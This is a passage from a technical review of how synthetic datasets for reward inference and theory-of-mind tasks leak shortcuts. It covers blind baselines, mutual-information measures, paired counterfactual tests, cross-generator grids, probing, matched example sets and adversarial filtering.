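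Models can also lose accuracy on other data after training on datasets without known shortcuts. OpenToM and ToMATO both passed the audit, but when Zhong and colleagues trained a model on OpenToM with the supervised method, its ToMATO score fell from 67.5% to 56.8%, a bigger drop than any in the Hi-ToM test. Reinforcement learning with reasoning raised the ToMATO score to 70.4%, so the training method matters as well as the data.

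Transfer can also look better than it is. Sclar and colleagues report that training a model with 8 billion parameters on ExploreToM raised its accuracy on ToMi by 27 points. This gain seems to contradict the results on Hi-ToM, but the model could have carried over the same shortcuts, since naming the first or last container correctly answers many questions in both ExploreToM and ToMi. Scores by question type would help to settle this. A gain mostly on ToMi's control questions would be little evidence of theory of mind, but a gain on false-belief questions would be much harder to explain by these shortcuts.

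As in the logic-puzzle experiments, all of these trained models are small by current standards, and larger ones might behave differently.

### Belief questions and intention questions

Zhong and colleagues conclude that questions a model can answer by tracking events, such as where someone believes an object is, are especially prone to shortcuts. They think questions about intentions are much less prone to shortcuts, because tracking events isn't enough to answer them. Inferring rewards is closer to answering questions about intentions, so this would be encouraging for reward inference if they are right.

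All eight datasets fit the claim. The four that failed contain tracking questions and no questions about intentions, while the four that passed also include questions about mental states such as attitudes, desires or intentions. Only one of the 70 ways to pick four datasets out of eight gives this split, so the pattern would be unlikely to arise by chance if the datasets were independent and otherwise alike.

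The four failures are not all independent, because He et al. adapted Hi-ToM's program from the one behind ToM-bAbi, and ToMi is a corrected version of ToM-bAbi. Two of the datasets that passed combine text with video, which makes simple rules about words less useful for any type of question. The failures also have different causes. ToMi's involves its control questions and FANToM's involves wording cues, so only Hi-ToM and ExploreToM are evidence that belief questions themselves are prone to shortcuts. The datasets that passed also contain belief questions, and the audit found no shortcut in those.

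A better test would compare the two kinds of question within one dataset, where the generator and writing style are the same. The training results allow a rough version of this comparison. On ToMATO, scores after supervised training were nearly the same for beliefs (87.2%) and intentions (86.9%). On OpenToM, they were 99% for the simplest location questions but only 65% for questions about a character's attitude, which fits the claim better. However, the score for the hardest location questions was also only 68%, so difficulty may matter more than question type.

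SimpleToM is a possible counterexample from outside the audit. Its questions cover what characters know, what they will do, and whether their behavior was reasonable. The last two kinds aren't quite about intentions, but they do require a step beyond tracking. Soubki and Rambow's very small models still scored 96.6% on the behavior questions and 100% on the judgment questions.

The contrast probably depends more on how directly the answer can be read from the record than on whether the question concerns a belief or an intention. In one OpenToM story, Matthew loves bananas and wants them within easy reach, and another character moves one away from him. To judge Matthew's attitude, a model has to combine what he wants with what happened. Many generators for reward inference produce easier questions. When an episode ends at the agent's favorite object, an inferrer only has to name the last object,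 just as naming the last container is often enough in ExploreToM. Such episodes pose a tracking question, even though the label is a goal.

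## Which tests show that data leak and that an inferrer uses the leak?

A dataset can contain a cue that a trained network doesn't use, so detecting the cue and showing that a network depends on it take separate tests. Tests on the data check whether some part of the input predicts the goal without the agent's choices. They don't require a trained inferrer, so it makes sense to start with them. Tests on the inferrer check whether its answers depend on the cue. The experiments below come from language inference, questions about images, and language models that look for errors in other agents' work. None of them tests meta-learned reward inference, and the reward-inference examples use made-up numbers.

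### Blind baselines, from sentences to videos

A blind baseline receives too little of the input to solve the task properly, so any success above chance indicates a regularity in the data. The best-known example comes from natural language inference. A model takes a premise, such as "Two dogs are running through a field", and a hypothesis, such as "The pets are sitting on a couch", and classifies whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (neutral).

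Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. On SNLI, a large collection of premise-hypothesis pairs, it was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common answer. On the two test sets of a later collection, MultiNLI, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35%.

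The cues came from how crowd workers had written the hypotheses. Each worker saw a premise and had to write one hypothesis for each label. Many contradictions contained a negation such as "nobody", neutral hypotheses often added a purpose, and entailed ones used general words such as "animal". The example in the instructions also added a purpose to its neutral hypothesis and used general words in its entailed one, which may have given workers the idea. Length was another cue, since the median neutral hypothesis had nine words, while 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer. The workers started from the label, like a generator that picks a goal first and then builds a world around it.

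*CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) is an early attempt to prevent such cues in a dataset written by a program. The dataset has 100,000 images of simple shapes and about a million questions about them. The program grouped the questions into families and discarded some until each family had roughly even answers. This worked for questions about an object's color, size, material or shape, where a network that saw only the question scored close to chance. But the network scored 60% on whether some object exists and 42% on counting, while always giving the most common answer would score 50% and 35%.

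Johnson and colleagues suggest that question length was the cue. Fewer objects match "large red cube" than "red cube", so longer questions more often have the answer "no". Questions from one family can have different numbers of conditions, so balancing the answers within a family doesn't remove the cue. As with the rule count in the logic puzzles, logic determines which answer the cue favors, and the program that generates the questions determines how strongly.

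A blind baseline's results are worth breaking down by type of question or, in reward inference, by type of goal, because the overall score can understate the leak. *DDRprog* (2018) reports that the question-only network scored 47.0% on all of CLEVR, compared with 42.1% for the most common answers and 92.6% for people. On questions that compare two counts, the network scored 70.0%, compared with 51.1% for the most common answers.

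Later blind tests often gave a ready-made model the question without the image. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* that this shows what the model already knows, but not what it could learn from regularities in the test itself. They split a test set into five parts, trained a language model on the questions and answers of four parts, and tested it on the fifth, without showing it any images or videos at either stage. They repeated this until they had tested on every part.

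| Test set | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, which had the largest gains based on unrounded scores, build their questions from templates. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which object is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 cases where they appear, and a bookcase is the right answer in none of the 42 where it appears. On MMMU, by contrast, the training barely improved the model's score, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the image, probably from general knowledge.

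Testing the blind model without training it would have missed the difference between MMStar and VSI-Bench. Before training, the model scored 24.2 on MMStar and 25.5 on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, both close to guessing. Training added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench.

In a setup close to reward inference, Brown and colleagues also used VSI-Bench's templates to generate 10,000 new questions and trained a video model on them. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. The first gain alone would have suggested that the model had become much better at interpreting video.

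A generator for reward inference can supply unlimited new episodes, so a blind baseline can learn the program's regularities from those instead of from the test set. Cross-validation is still useful for a fixed test set, because a small sample can have accidental regularities. In both cases, all episodes from the same agent or world should stay on the same side of the split, or the baseline may recognize individual agents or worlds instead of finding a general regularity. When Brown and colleagues kept all VSI-Bench questions about a scene together, the score of a simpler diagnostic model fell from 43.0 to 38.8, though the language model's gain fell only from 17.9 to 17.0.

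### Four blind baselines for reward inference

The artifacts described so far suggest four baselines, each trained to output the goal:

| Baseline | What it sees | What a high score points to |
|---|---|---|
| Goal frequency only | The training labels, so it always gives the most common goal | Uneven weights in the goal grammar, or later filters |
| World only | The layout before the agent moves | Rules that place the goal differently from other objects |
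| Length only | The number of recorded steps | Endings, cuts or padding that depend on the goal |
| Last frame only | The final state | Episodes that stop at the goal |

The goal-frequency baseline is the score the other three must beat. If 81% of agents want a single object, a world-only model that identifies the goal type 81% of the time does no better than always guessing "single object", so its accuracy is not evidence of a leak.

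Each baseline should be a new model trained on the reduced input. Blanking out most of a trained inferrer's input is quicker, but the inferrer wasn't trained on blanks, so they could be the only reason for a low score. The baseline should also be about as large as the inferrer and train for as long, or the inferrer may learn a cue that the baseline was too weak to learn.

A high last-frame score can also come from how the programmer defined the label. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examines benchmarks for identifying the step that made an agent fail. In τ-bench, one of these benchmarks, replaying the runs confirmed a decisive step for only 11.1% of failures. For the rest, the label is a convention and usually marks the point where the agent gave up. Where most failures are of this second kind, choosing the last step is almost always right.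 On the failures with a confirmed step, rules based on position did little better than chance. A reward-inference dataset would have the same problem if its programmer labeled each episode with the object the agent ended up at. The last-frame baseline would score 100%, even if a wall kept the agent from its favorite object in some episodes.

Partial credit can also make a trivial baseline score almost as well as a model. In the Aegis benchmark, the task is to name all the agents responsible for a failure. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 with a baseline that blames every agent. With partial credit, GPT-4.1 scored 50.0% and the baseline scored 49.2%. When only the exact set of agents counted, GPT-4.1 scored 20.7% and the baseline scored 1.5%. Partial credit for composite goals could similarly reward a baseline that names every object in the world.

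### Measuring a leak in bits

A baseline's accuracy depends on how many goals there are and how common each one is, which makes it hard to compare leaks across generators. Mutual information avoids this problem. The uncertainty about the goal G is its entropy, H(G) = −Σ p(g) log₂ p(g), measured in bits. A cue C reduces it by

I(G; C) = H(G) − H(G | C),

where H(G | C) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the cue. Normalized mutual information is I(G; C) / H(G). It is 0 if the cue reveals nothing and 1 if it always identifies the goal. (Some definitions divide by other quantities, so one should check before comparing published values.)

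Suppose there are four equally likely goals, so H(G) is 2 bits. A cue points to the right goal 70% of the time and to each of the other three 10% of the time. The remaining uncertainty is

−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 3 × 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 1.36 bits.

The cue therefore carries 0.64 of the 2 bits, for a normalized value of 0.32.

Cues with similar accuracy can reveal very different amounts of information. If the cue is still right 70% of the time but always confuses the same two goals with each other, it carries 1.12 bits, or 0.56 of the 2 bits needed to identify the goal. In the earlier example with objects 3, 7, 7 and 12 steps away, a guess based on the step count is right 75% of the time. The step count settles the goal in half of the episodes and narrows it to two candidates in the other half, so it carries 1.5 bits, or 0.75. An inferrer with such a cue needs little further evidence to be certain of the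 goal.

A trained baseline gives a lower bound on the leak. Its expected log loss in bits is never less than H(G | C), so a baseline with a loss of 1.5 bits on new episodes indicates a leak of at least 0.5 of the 2 bits. Counting how often each goal occurs with each value of the cue gives a direct estimate of mutual information, but this estimate tends to be too high in small samples. With four goals, 50 equally common step counts and 1,000 episodes, an irrelevant cue would appear to carry about 0.1 bits. Shuffling the goal labels and repeating the calculation shows how much of an estimate is due to chance.

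### False alarms and missed leaks

Neither accuracy nor mutual information distinguishes an artifact from a valid prior. If the goal is the farther of two objects in 80% of worlds, a world-only baseline is right 80% of the time and the layout carries 0.28 bits of information about the goal. These scores are a false alarm if the same proportion holds where the inferrer will be used. A programmer can calculate the score that the intended prior would produce and check whether the baseline exceeds it. If the baseline scores 90% when the intended prior accounts for only 80%, something else in the layout predicts the goal. The goal-swap test can then show whether the code makes the layout depend on the goal.

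A high last-frame score is also a false alarm if people will use the inferrer only on finished episodes that end at the agent's goal.

A test that gives a model only part of the input can miss a leak. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) shows this by hiding the label in two code words, one added to the premise and one to the hypothesis. If the premise contains A, for example, then B in the hypothesis means entailment, F means contradiction and D means neutral. Each code word appears equally often with all three labels, so neither one predicts the label on its own, but a model that sees both can work out the label without understanding either sentence.

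Real data contain weaker versions of this. On SNLI, a hypothesis-only model scored 70.1%. When Feng and colleagues also gave it the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6%, solving about 15% of the examples the first model had missed. In one example, the added noun is "camera" and the hypothesis is that a boy is crying. The model correctly answers "contradiction", apparently because premises that mention a camera often describe someone smiling at it. The noun provides a little real evidence, but a model that uses it this way answers without the rest of the premise.

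Step counts can also leak an agent's goal in a way that a length-only baseline misses. Suppose each agent wants one of four colors, and the program scatters the colored objects at random. A model given only the number of steps can't predict the color better than chance, nor can a model given only the layout. Only a model given both can match the number of steps to an object. A second run of the length-only baseline should therefore include the layout. The corresponding measure is I(G; C | W), the information that the cue C (here, the step count) adds about the goal G when the world W (here, the layout) is already known.

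No set of baselines can cover every combination. Feng and colleagues compare baselines to hypothesis tests, where a low score rules out only the pattern that the baseline tests for. Brown and colleagues likewise treat a small gain as a lower bound, since a stronger model might achieve a larger one. In reward inference, baselines can also miss cues in the agents' own habits. If a planner breaks ties by always trying "up" first, that habit is visible only in the moves, which all four baselines leave out.

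### Scoring the inferrer where the cue fails

The simplest test of a trained inferrer is to score it on the examples that a blind baseline gets wrong. Gururangan and colleagues retrained three leading language-inference models and tested them on these "hard" examples. The best model scored 86.5% on all of SNLI, 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. They conclude that such models rely heavily on the cues. This is plausible, but the hard examples may also be more difficult for a model that does read the premise.

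The same comparison can show that two systems with equal scores work differently. On AFTraj, a benchmark for finding the first faulty turn in an agent's run, Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a classifier that is given only one turn at a time. Each was right on 82 of 163 runs, but both were right on only 36. GPT-4.1 was right on 46 of the 81 runs that the classifier missed, so it must have used information beyond the classifier's cue.

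In reward inference, however, even a perfect reasoner can score low on hard examples. The earlier example with near and far objects shows this if the agent's first steps point to the object it wants 75% of the time. The world-only baseline always guesses the far object, so its hard examples are the episodes where the agent wants the near one. The reference posterior gives the near object a probability of 0.43 when the steps point to it and 0.08 when they don't, so it also always favors the far object and gets every hard example wrong. An inferrer that ignored placement would get 75% of them right.

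Accuracy does not show how much the reference posterior gains from using the path, but expected log loss does. It is 0.42 nats for the reference posterior and 0.50 nats for the world-only baseline. An inferrer's score on hard examples is therefore informative only when compared with the reference posterior's score on the same examples.

### Changing the cue and keeping the agent's choices

A more direct test uses paired examples that differ in the cue but not in the agent's choices. If the inferrer's answer changes within a pair, the cue must have caused the change. According to *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), Srikanth and Rudinger proposed a similar approach in natural language inference in 2022 to find out whether models that see both sentences use the cues that hypothesis-only models reveal.

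Xu and Gao give the most detailed recent demonstration. They used 311 runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games. The benchmark's program creates an error at a known step by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at that step, then lets the run continue. The later steps happen to contain no written reasoning, so the last step with reasoning is the faulty one in 310 of the 311 runs.

Language models that had not trained on these runs didn't use the leak. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found the faulty step 56% to 59% of the time. Two much smaller models, fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels, scored 99.7% to 100% on runs from tasks they hadn't trained on.

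Xu and Gao then had another language model write plausible reasoning for the empty steps after the error. The error stayed where it was, but the reasoning now continued to the end of the run. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost. Each fine-tuned model has two figures because Xu and Gao trained it twice.

| Model | Fine-tuned on the benchmark? | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 4.2 |
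| Claude Sonnet 5 | No | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 30.9 and 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Yes | 97.7 and 99.0 |

Some loss could come from the extra text itself, so Xu and Gao tested a classifier that scores each step separately and can't detect where the reasoning stops. It lost 9.0 points, so the text doesn't explain most of the fine-tuned models' losses. They also added a generic sentence to every step before the error, which didn't move the end of the reasoning, and the fine-tuned models lost no points.

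At most 8.4% of the fine-tuned models' answers moved to the new last step with reasoning, and most of the wrong answers fell between the error and the end of the run. The models depended on the cue without following it exactly, so checking only whether answers moved with it would have missed the problem. A paired test should record the loss in accuracy as well as where the answers go.

The experiment covers one benchmark, one way of creating errors and two sizes of fine-tuned model, and it tests whether models detect errors rather than goals. Still, a reward inferrer trained on one generator is in much the same position as the fine-tuned models, because finding the generator's cues helps it predict its training labels.

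Pairs are easy to make with a generator. If the program always lists the goal first among the objects, one can reorder the list and leave the world and the path unchanged. Cues that affect behavior take more care. Moving an object can change which paths make sense, so the evidence from the path has to stay the same. (The object-swap test for infants does this for location and identity.)

In the example with near and far objects, one path in the pair could favor the nearer object and the other could favor the farther object equally strongly. An inferrer that ignores distance gives the favored object a probability of 0.75 in both cases. An exact Bayesian inferrer trained on the lopsided generator gives it 0.43 when it is near and 0.92 when it is far. The difference between the two probabilities therefore shows how heavily an inferrer relies on distance, but not whether that reliance is an error.

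### Comparing several generators

Paired examples require someone to suspect a particular cue, but a train-by-test grid can reveal a problem that nobody thought of. The programmer writes several generators for the same inference problem, trains one inferrer on each and tests every inferrer on every generator. Each row of the grid is a training generator and each column is a test generator. Scores should be compared only within a column, because some generators produce harder episodes than others. An inferrer that does much worse than the one trained on that column's generator has failed to transfer.

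CLEVR includes an early and incomplete version of this test. Johnson and colleagues made one set of images in which cubes had four of the eight colors and cylinders had the other four, and a second set with the colors swapped. They trained networks only on the first set, so there is no comparison with a network trained on the second. On questions about the color of a cube or cylinder, the strongest network's accuracy fell from 85% on the first set to 51% on the second. Its accuracy stayed about the same for spheres, which had all eight colors in both sets, so the swapped images were not harder in general. Accuracy fell on cubes and cylinders because the network had learned to use shape as a cue to color.

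A grid can't reveal an artifact that all its generators share. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) tests for shared artifacts by training blind baselines on SNLI and on data written by three language models, then testing each baseline on all four datasets. Baselines trained on one language model's data did much better on the other language models' data than on SNLI, which suggests that the language models share some biases. Programmers can run the same check on their generators before training any inferrers. If a world-only baseline trained on one generator also succeeds on another, the two generators probably share a placement rule, which an inferrer could use to pass the cross-generator test.

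Averaging over the grid can also mislead, so the results should be reported for every cell. Two-thirds of the AFTraj failures Xu and Gao used were artificial errors, and the rest were mistakes agents made on their own. The classifier that sees one turn at a time found 65.7% of the artificial errors and 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. The two tied overall only because of the mix of errors. Task type may explain part of the contrast, since every coding failure in the set was artificial.

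### Splitting the loss with the reference posterior

In a world small enough for exact calculation, the reference posterior can show how much of a poor result in the grid comes from a mismatched prior and how much from the network's errors.

Let pᵢ and pⱼ be the reference posteriors of generators i and j, and let qᵢ be the output of an inferrer trained on i. On data from j, the lowest possible expected log loss is that of pⱼ. The inferrer's excess over this minimum is

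excess = Eⱼ[KL(pⱼ ‖ pᵢ)] + Eⱼ[log pᵢ(r) − log qᵢ(r)],

where Eⱼ is an average over examples from j and r is the true goal. This follows from writing log(pⱼ/qᵢ) as log(pⱼ/pᵢ) + log(pᵢ/qᵢ).

The **divergence** term, on the left, depends only on the two programs. It is the loss that even a perfect Bayesian inferrer would have after training on i. If it is large, better training on i won't reduce it, and the programmer has to decide which generator is closer to the setting of use. The **departure** term, on the right, compares the network with the exact answer for its training generator. If it is large and positive, the network does worse on j's episodes than that exact answer would. The network may never have learned to interpret behavior, or may do so only on familiar episodes.

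The example with near and far objects shows how the terms behave. The goal is the farther object in 80% of generator i's worlds and 50% of generator j's. In both, the first steps point toward the goal 75% of the time. The table gives the excess loss, in nats, of three possible inferrers trained on i.

| Inferrer | Excess on i | Excess on j | Divergence | Departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches pᵢ exactly | 0 | 0.176 | 0.176 | 0 |
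| Ignores the path | 0.085 | 0.354 | 0.176 | 0.178 |
| Ignores placement | 0.147 | 0 | 0.176 | −0.176 |

The inferrer that matches pᵢ loses accuracy on j, but its reasoning is sound. The inferrer that ignores the agent's path has the same divergence plus a departure of about the same size. It still does better on i than the inferrer that ignores placement, so someone choosing between these two on held-out data from i would pick the one that ignores the agent's path.

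The departure term can be negative, as in the last row. An inferrer that failed to learn the artifact is closer to the right answer on j than pᵢ is. A negative value is good for performance on j but still means that the network doesn't match its training generator. The average of KL(pᵢ ‖ qᵢ) over the same episodes measures the mismatch itself. This average is never negative, and for the last inferrer it is 0.17.

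In the SimpleLogic cross-test, both samplers have the same reference posterior, so all of the excess loss is departure.

The split doesn't work for every pair of generators. If i never produces some goal that occurs in j, the divergence is infinite. If i's agents would never take a path that j's agents take, pᵢ isn't defined for that path. Exact posteriors usually can't be computed for larger worlds. An approximation can replace them, but its error affects both terms.

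### Looking inside the network

Aru and colleagues recommend that researchers testing for theory of mind examine a network's internal representations as well as its task performance. One method is linear probing, which trains a simple classifier to read a quantity from the network's internal activity. If a probe can recover how far away the goal was, the network has encoded distance. But distance may serve a legitimate purpose, such as estimating effort, or the network may not use it to choose an answer.

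Aru and colleagues therefore suggest ablation as a second step, which means removing the part of the network that seems responsible and checking whether the network can still do the task. For a reward inferrer, one could remove the component that encodes distance and repeat the paired test. If the inferrer's answers change from 0.43 and 0.92 to about 0.75 in both cases, the component was carrying the distance cue. If nothing changes, the network may not use that component, or it may store the same information elsewhere. Removing a random component of similar size is a useful control, because almost any large enough damage will change the output.

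A probe can also pick up the generator's artifacts. Xu and Gao trained a linear classifier on Qwen3-8B's internal activity to find faulty turns in AFTraj. It found 77.8% of the artificial errors but only 30.9% of the natural ones. A test on artificial errors alone might have suggested that Qwen3-8B represents errors in general. A probe for an agent's goal therefore needs the same cross-generator test as the inferrer.

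The table summarizes what each test can establish.

| Test | What a pass establishes | What a failure establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Blind baseline: scores no higher than the intended prior allows | This model found no extra cue in this part of the input. Cues may remain in other parts, in combinations or in the agents' moves. | Part of the input predicts the goal better than intended. The inferrer may or may not use it. |
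| Normalized mutual information: close to zero | This cue alone reveals little. It may reveal more together with the world. | The cue reveals a measurable share of the goal, which may be a valid prior. |
| Examples the baseline gets wrong: inferrer matches the reference posterior's score | The inferrer does as well as exact reasoning where the cue misleads. | The inferrer does worse than exact reasoning there, because of the cue or because the examples are hard. |
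| Paired examples: output stays the same | The inferrer doesn't depend on this cue in these examples. | The inferrer depends on the cue. This is an error only if the cue is invalid in the setting of use. |
| Train-by-test grid: inferrer does as well as the native one | The inferrer transfers between these generators, which may still share an artifact. | Something differs between the generators, either the exact posterior or how well the network approximates it. |
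| Reference posterior: inferrer matches it on the test generator's episodes | The network reasons as its training generator implies. That generator's prior may still be wrong. | The network departs from exact reasoning. Its loss may still be lower if it ignored an artifact. |
| Probing and ablation: removing the encoded cue changes nothing | The network doesn't need this component for these answers. It may use a copy elsewhere. | The component matters for the answers, provided that removing a random one has less effect. |

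## Can a generator be built that leaves no shortcut?

Strictly speaking, no generator can be free of shortcuts, because every generator has some prior over goals and some agent population, and an inferrer can learn the peculiarities of both. But a programmer can remove many artifacts, including some that nobody has noticed, and can choose a training target or a model design that makes others useless. The evidence for building structure into the model comes from a theory-of-mind benchmark, and the evidence for the other remedies comes from logic problems, language inference and chest X-rays. None of the experiments below tests meta-learned reward inference.

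### Matched examples

Discarding examples until the answers balance is wasteful, as the logic puzzles showed, and it removes only the cues someone has thought of. A matched design instead builds examples in small sets, so that the same material appears with every answer.

In *Can Neural Networks Understand Logical Entailment?*, Evans, Saxton and colleagues (2018) designed such sets for pairs of logical formulas. Formula A entails formula B if B is true whenever A is. When a program samples entailing and non-entailing pairs separately, the two groups differ. In the entailing pairs, A was true under 3.7 combinations of truth values on average, compared with 10.3 in the other pairs. A network could use this difference without comparing A with B.

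Evans and colleagues therefore search for four formulas such that A₁ entails B₁ and A₂ entails B₂, but A₁ doesn't entail B₂ and A₂ doesn't entail B₁. For example, "p" entails "p or q", and "neither p nor q" entails "not q", but neither entailment holds if you swap the conclusions. Every formula then appears in one true and one false entailment, so no property of a single formula can predict the answer, including properties nobody has thought of.

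Properties that depend on both formulas can still correlate with the answer. On average, B contained 1.25 variables that were missing from A when the entailment held, and 1.60 when it didn't. A network that received the symbols in each formula without their order scored 57.1% on the standard test set, compared with 50% for guessing. The design also narrows the range of problems. For instance, a contradiction can't serve as A₁ or A₂ because it entails everything.

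In *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018) made the matched examples almost identical. A satisfiability (SAT) problem is a list of clauses such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and their network, NeuroSAT, predicts whether any assignment of truth values satisfies every clause. The generator adds random clauses until no assignment works, then makes a second version by reversing one condition in the last clause. The second version is always solvable, because every assignment that satisfied the earlier clauses violated all the conditions in the last one and so meets the reversed condition. The two versions have opposite labels but differ in only one of about a thousand conditions.

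NeuroSAT classified 85% of new problems correctly. Selsam and colleagues could also read a working assignment from its internal activity for 70% of the solvable problems, although the training labels contained no assignments. When they translated other tasks, such as graph coloring, into SAT problems, they recovered solutions for 85% of the 4,888 solvable cases. *Concept Learning in the Wild* (2024) later found that NeuroSAT runs a variant of WalkSAT, a search algorithm that changes the value of one variable at a time. It does not explain what guides the many changes NeuroSAT makes in its first 30 rounds. A network can therefore learn a real procedure from matched data, but its design matters too, since an LSTM, a general-purpose network for sequences, never exceeded 50% accuracy even on its training problems.

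If the difference between matched examples always takes one of a few forms, a network can memorize those forms. In a further experiment, Selsam and colleagues planted one of three small contradictions in each unsolvable problem and a slightly altered copy of it in the solvable partner. The pairs again differed in a single condition, but the same type of network now reached 100% accuracy, apparently by recognizing the three contradictions. Selsam and colleagues don't expect it to recognize any others.

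### A matched set for reward inference

The same idea could work for goals, though the design proposed here is untested. The program fills the left five columns of an 11-column grid with random walls and one ball, reflects them onto the right five columns, and starts the agent in the middle column. One ball is red and the other blue. The program records the agent walking to the left ball and reflects that path to get a path to the right one. It then swaps the colors and uses both paths again.

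| World | Path leads left | Path leads right |
|---|---|---|
| Red ball on the left | Agent wants red | Agent wants blue |
| Blue ball on the left | Agent wants blue | Agent wants red |

Each world and each path appears with both goals, and all four paths have the same length. A blind baseline will score 50% if it is given only the starting layout, only the path, only the number of steps, or only the layout and the number of steps together.

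Two simple rules still work. If the recording runs until the agent arrives, an inferrer can name the ball at the end of the path. If the program stops all the recordings early after the same number of steps, the inferrer can name the ball closer to the agent's last position. In a mirrored world, that second rule is never wrong once the two paths have separated.

To break the second rule, the program needs some worlds with unequal distances. Suppose one ball is three cells to the agent's left and the other is seven cells to its right, and the recording shows a single step to the right. The agent is now four cells from the left ball and six from the right one. The direction of the step still shows that the agent wants the right ball, so picking the closer ball gives the wrong answer. An agent that wants the left ball can appear in the same world with a recording of the same length, so the set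 remains matched.

Matching the worlds doesn't make the agents any more like people. If the planner always moves up before it moves sideways, all four paths will go up first. The design also removes legitimate information. When both balls are equally far away, the path can't show how much effort the agent would make for its favorite. Since each goal is equally common in every world, the inferrer also learns a uniform prior, which a user with better information has to replace afterwards.

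### Randomization and mixtures of generators

Randomization is an easier way to remove some of the same cues. Evans and colleagues randomly renamed the variables each time a network trained on an example. This raised accuracy by 7 to 15 points for networks that receive each formula's structure as a tree, and by 2 to 3 points for weaker networks. A reward-inference generator can randomly swap colors and rotate the world so that no color or side is correlated with the goal. But this leaves relations between objects unchanged. If the goal is usually farther away than the decoy, it still will be after any rotation.

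Mixing data from several generators can weaken a cue that only one of them produces, but a cue they all share will remain. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of data from two samplers, and it failed on data from a slightly changed third. They saw no sign that enriching the training data further would eventually teach the network to reason, though they report only one mixture.

Mixing can also create a new cue, which is the source of each example. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks to detect diseases in chest X-rays, using data from one or two of four hospital datasets. They split the test images into four groups, by which of two hospitals they came from and whether the disease was present, and measured accuracy on the worst group. Adding the second hospital's data to the training set lowered this accuracy in 43% of cases (47 of 108),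 even though the test included images from that hospital.

The likely cause is that disease rates differ between the datasets. A collapsed lung appears in 9.25% of the images in one and 0.31% in another. X-rays contain traces of the hospital that took them, so a network can recognize the hospital and guess the disease from its rate there. In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose for the groups where this guess would be right and fell for those where it would be wrong. Balancing the disease rates often helped, but in some of the cases where adding the second hospital's data had lowered the worst group's accuracy, balancing lowered it further.

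The example with near and far objects shows how this could happen with generators. Suppose one program makes the farther object the goal in 80% of worlds, another does so in 20%, and each supplies half the training data. If their worlds look alike, the two biases cancel, and an early path that favors the near object by 3 to 1 gives it a probability of 0.75. But if the first program draws long walls and the second short ones, the inferrer can tell their worlds apart. It then learns to give the near object a probability of 0.43 in worlds with long walls and 0.92 in worlds with short ones. Both artifacts remain, and in a real building the inferrer's answer would depend on the length of the walls.

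A programmer can test whether a world's layout reveals which generator made it by training a classifier to identify the generator from the layout alone. If the classifier succeeds, the inferrer can probably do the same. Using the same code to draw the worlds in every generator would remove most of these traces, and the goals, the planners and their mistakes could still vary.

### Adversarial filtering

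Filtering removes examples that are too easy to predict, without requiring anyone to name the cue. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced a widely used method called AFLite, which works as follows:

1. Train a model on a small part of the data, set that part aside, and use the model to turn every other example into a list of numbers.
2. Split these examples at random many times. For each split, train a simple classifier on one part and have it predict the labels of the other.
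3. Score each example by how often the classifiers predicted its label correctly.
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores, provided that they exceed a threshold. Repeat from step 2 until too few examples qualify or the dataset reaches a minimum size.

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, first tested AFLite on artificial data with a known cue. The task was to tell points in an inner ring from points in an outer one, which a linear classifier can't do. They then added features that the linear classifier could use, which revealed the answer for 75% of the points. AFLite removed many of the points with the cue. On the remaining data, the linear classifier did badly again, but a more flexible one could still solve the task.

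They also filtered the SNLI language-inference data from 550,000 examples down to 182,000. The table compares models trained on all the data, on a random third and on the filtered third. The first three tests contain hypotheses that reuse the premise's words without following from it.

| Test | All data | Random third | Filtered third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words in the hypothesis | 88.4 | 56.6 | 94.1 |
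| Hypothesis is a continuous part of the premise | 28.2 | 19.6 | 46.3 |
| Hypothesis is a complete phrase from the premise | 21.7 | 13.8 | 38.5 |
| World and commonsense knowledge | 51.8 | 56.4 | 53.9 |

Filtering helped most where word overlap is misleading. But on knowledge questions, the random third did slightly better than the filtered third, perhaps because AFLite had removed some examples that teach such knowledge. On a test of who does what to whom, the filtered data lowered the score from 72.6 to 69.9.

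AFLite can't distinguish an artifact from clear evidence, since both make an example easy to predict. In reward inference, the easiest example may be one where the agent walks straight to its goal. If the classifiers' input includes the path, the filter may discard the best demonstrations and keep the confusing ones. It would be safer to give the classifiers only the starting layout or the number of steps.

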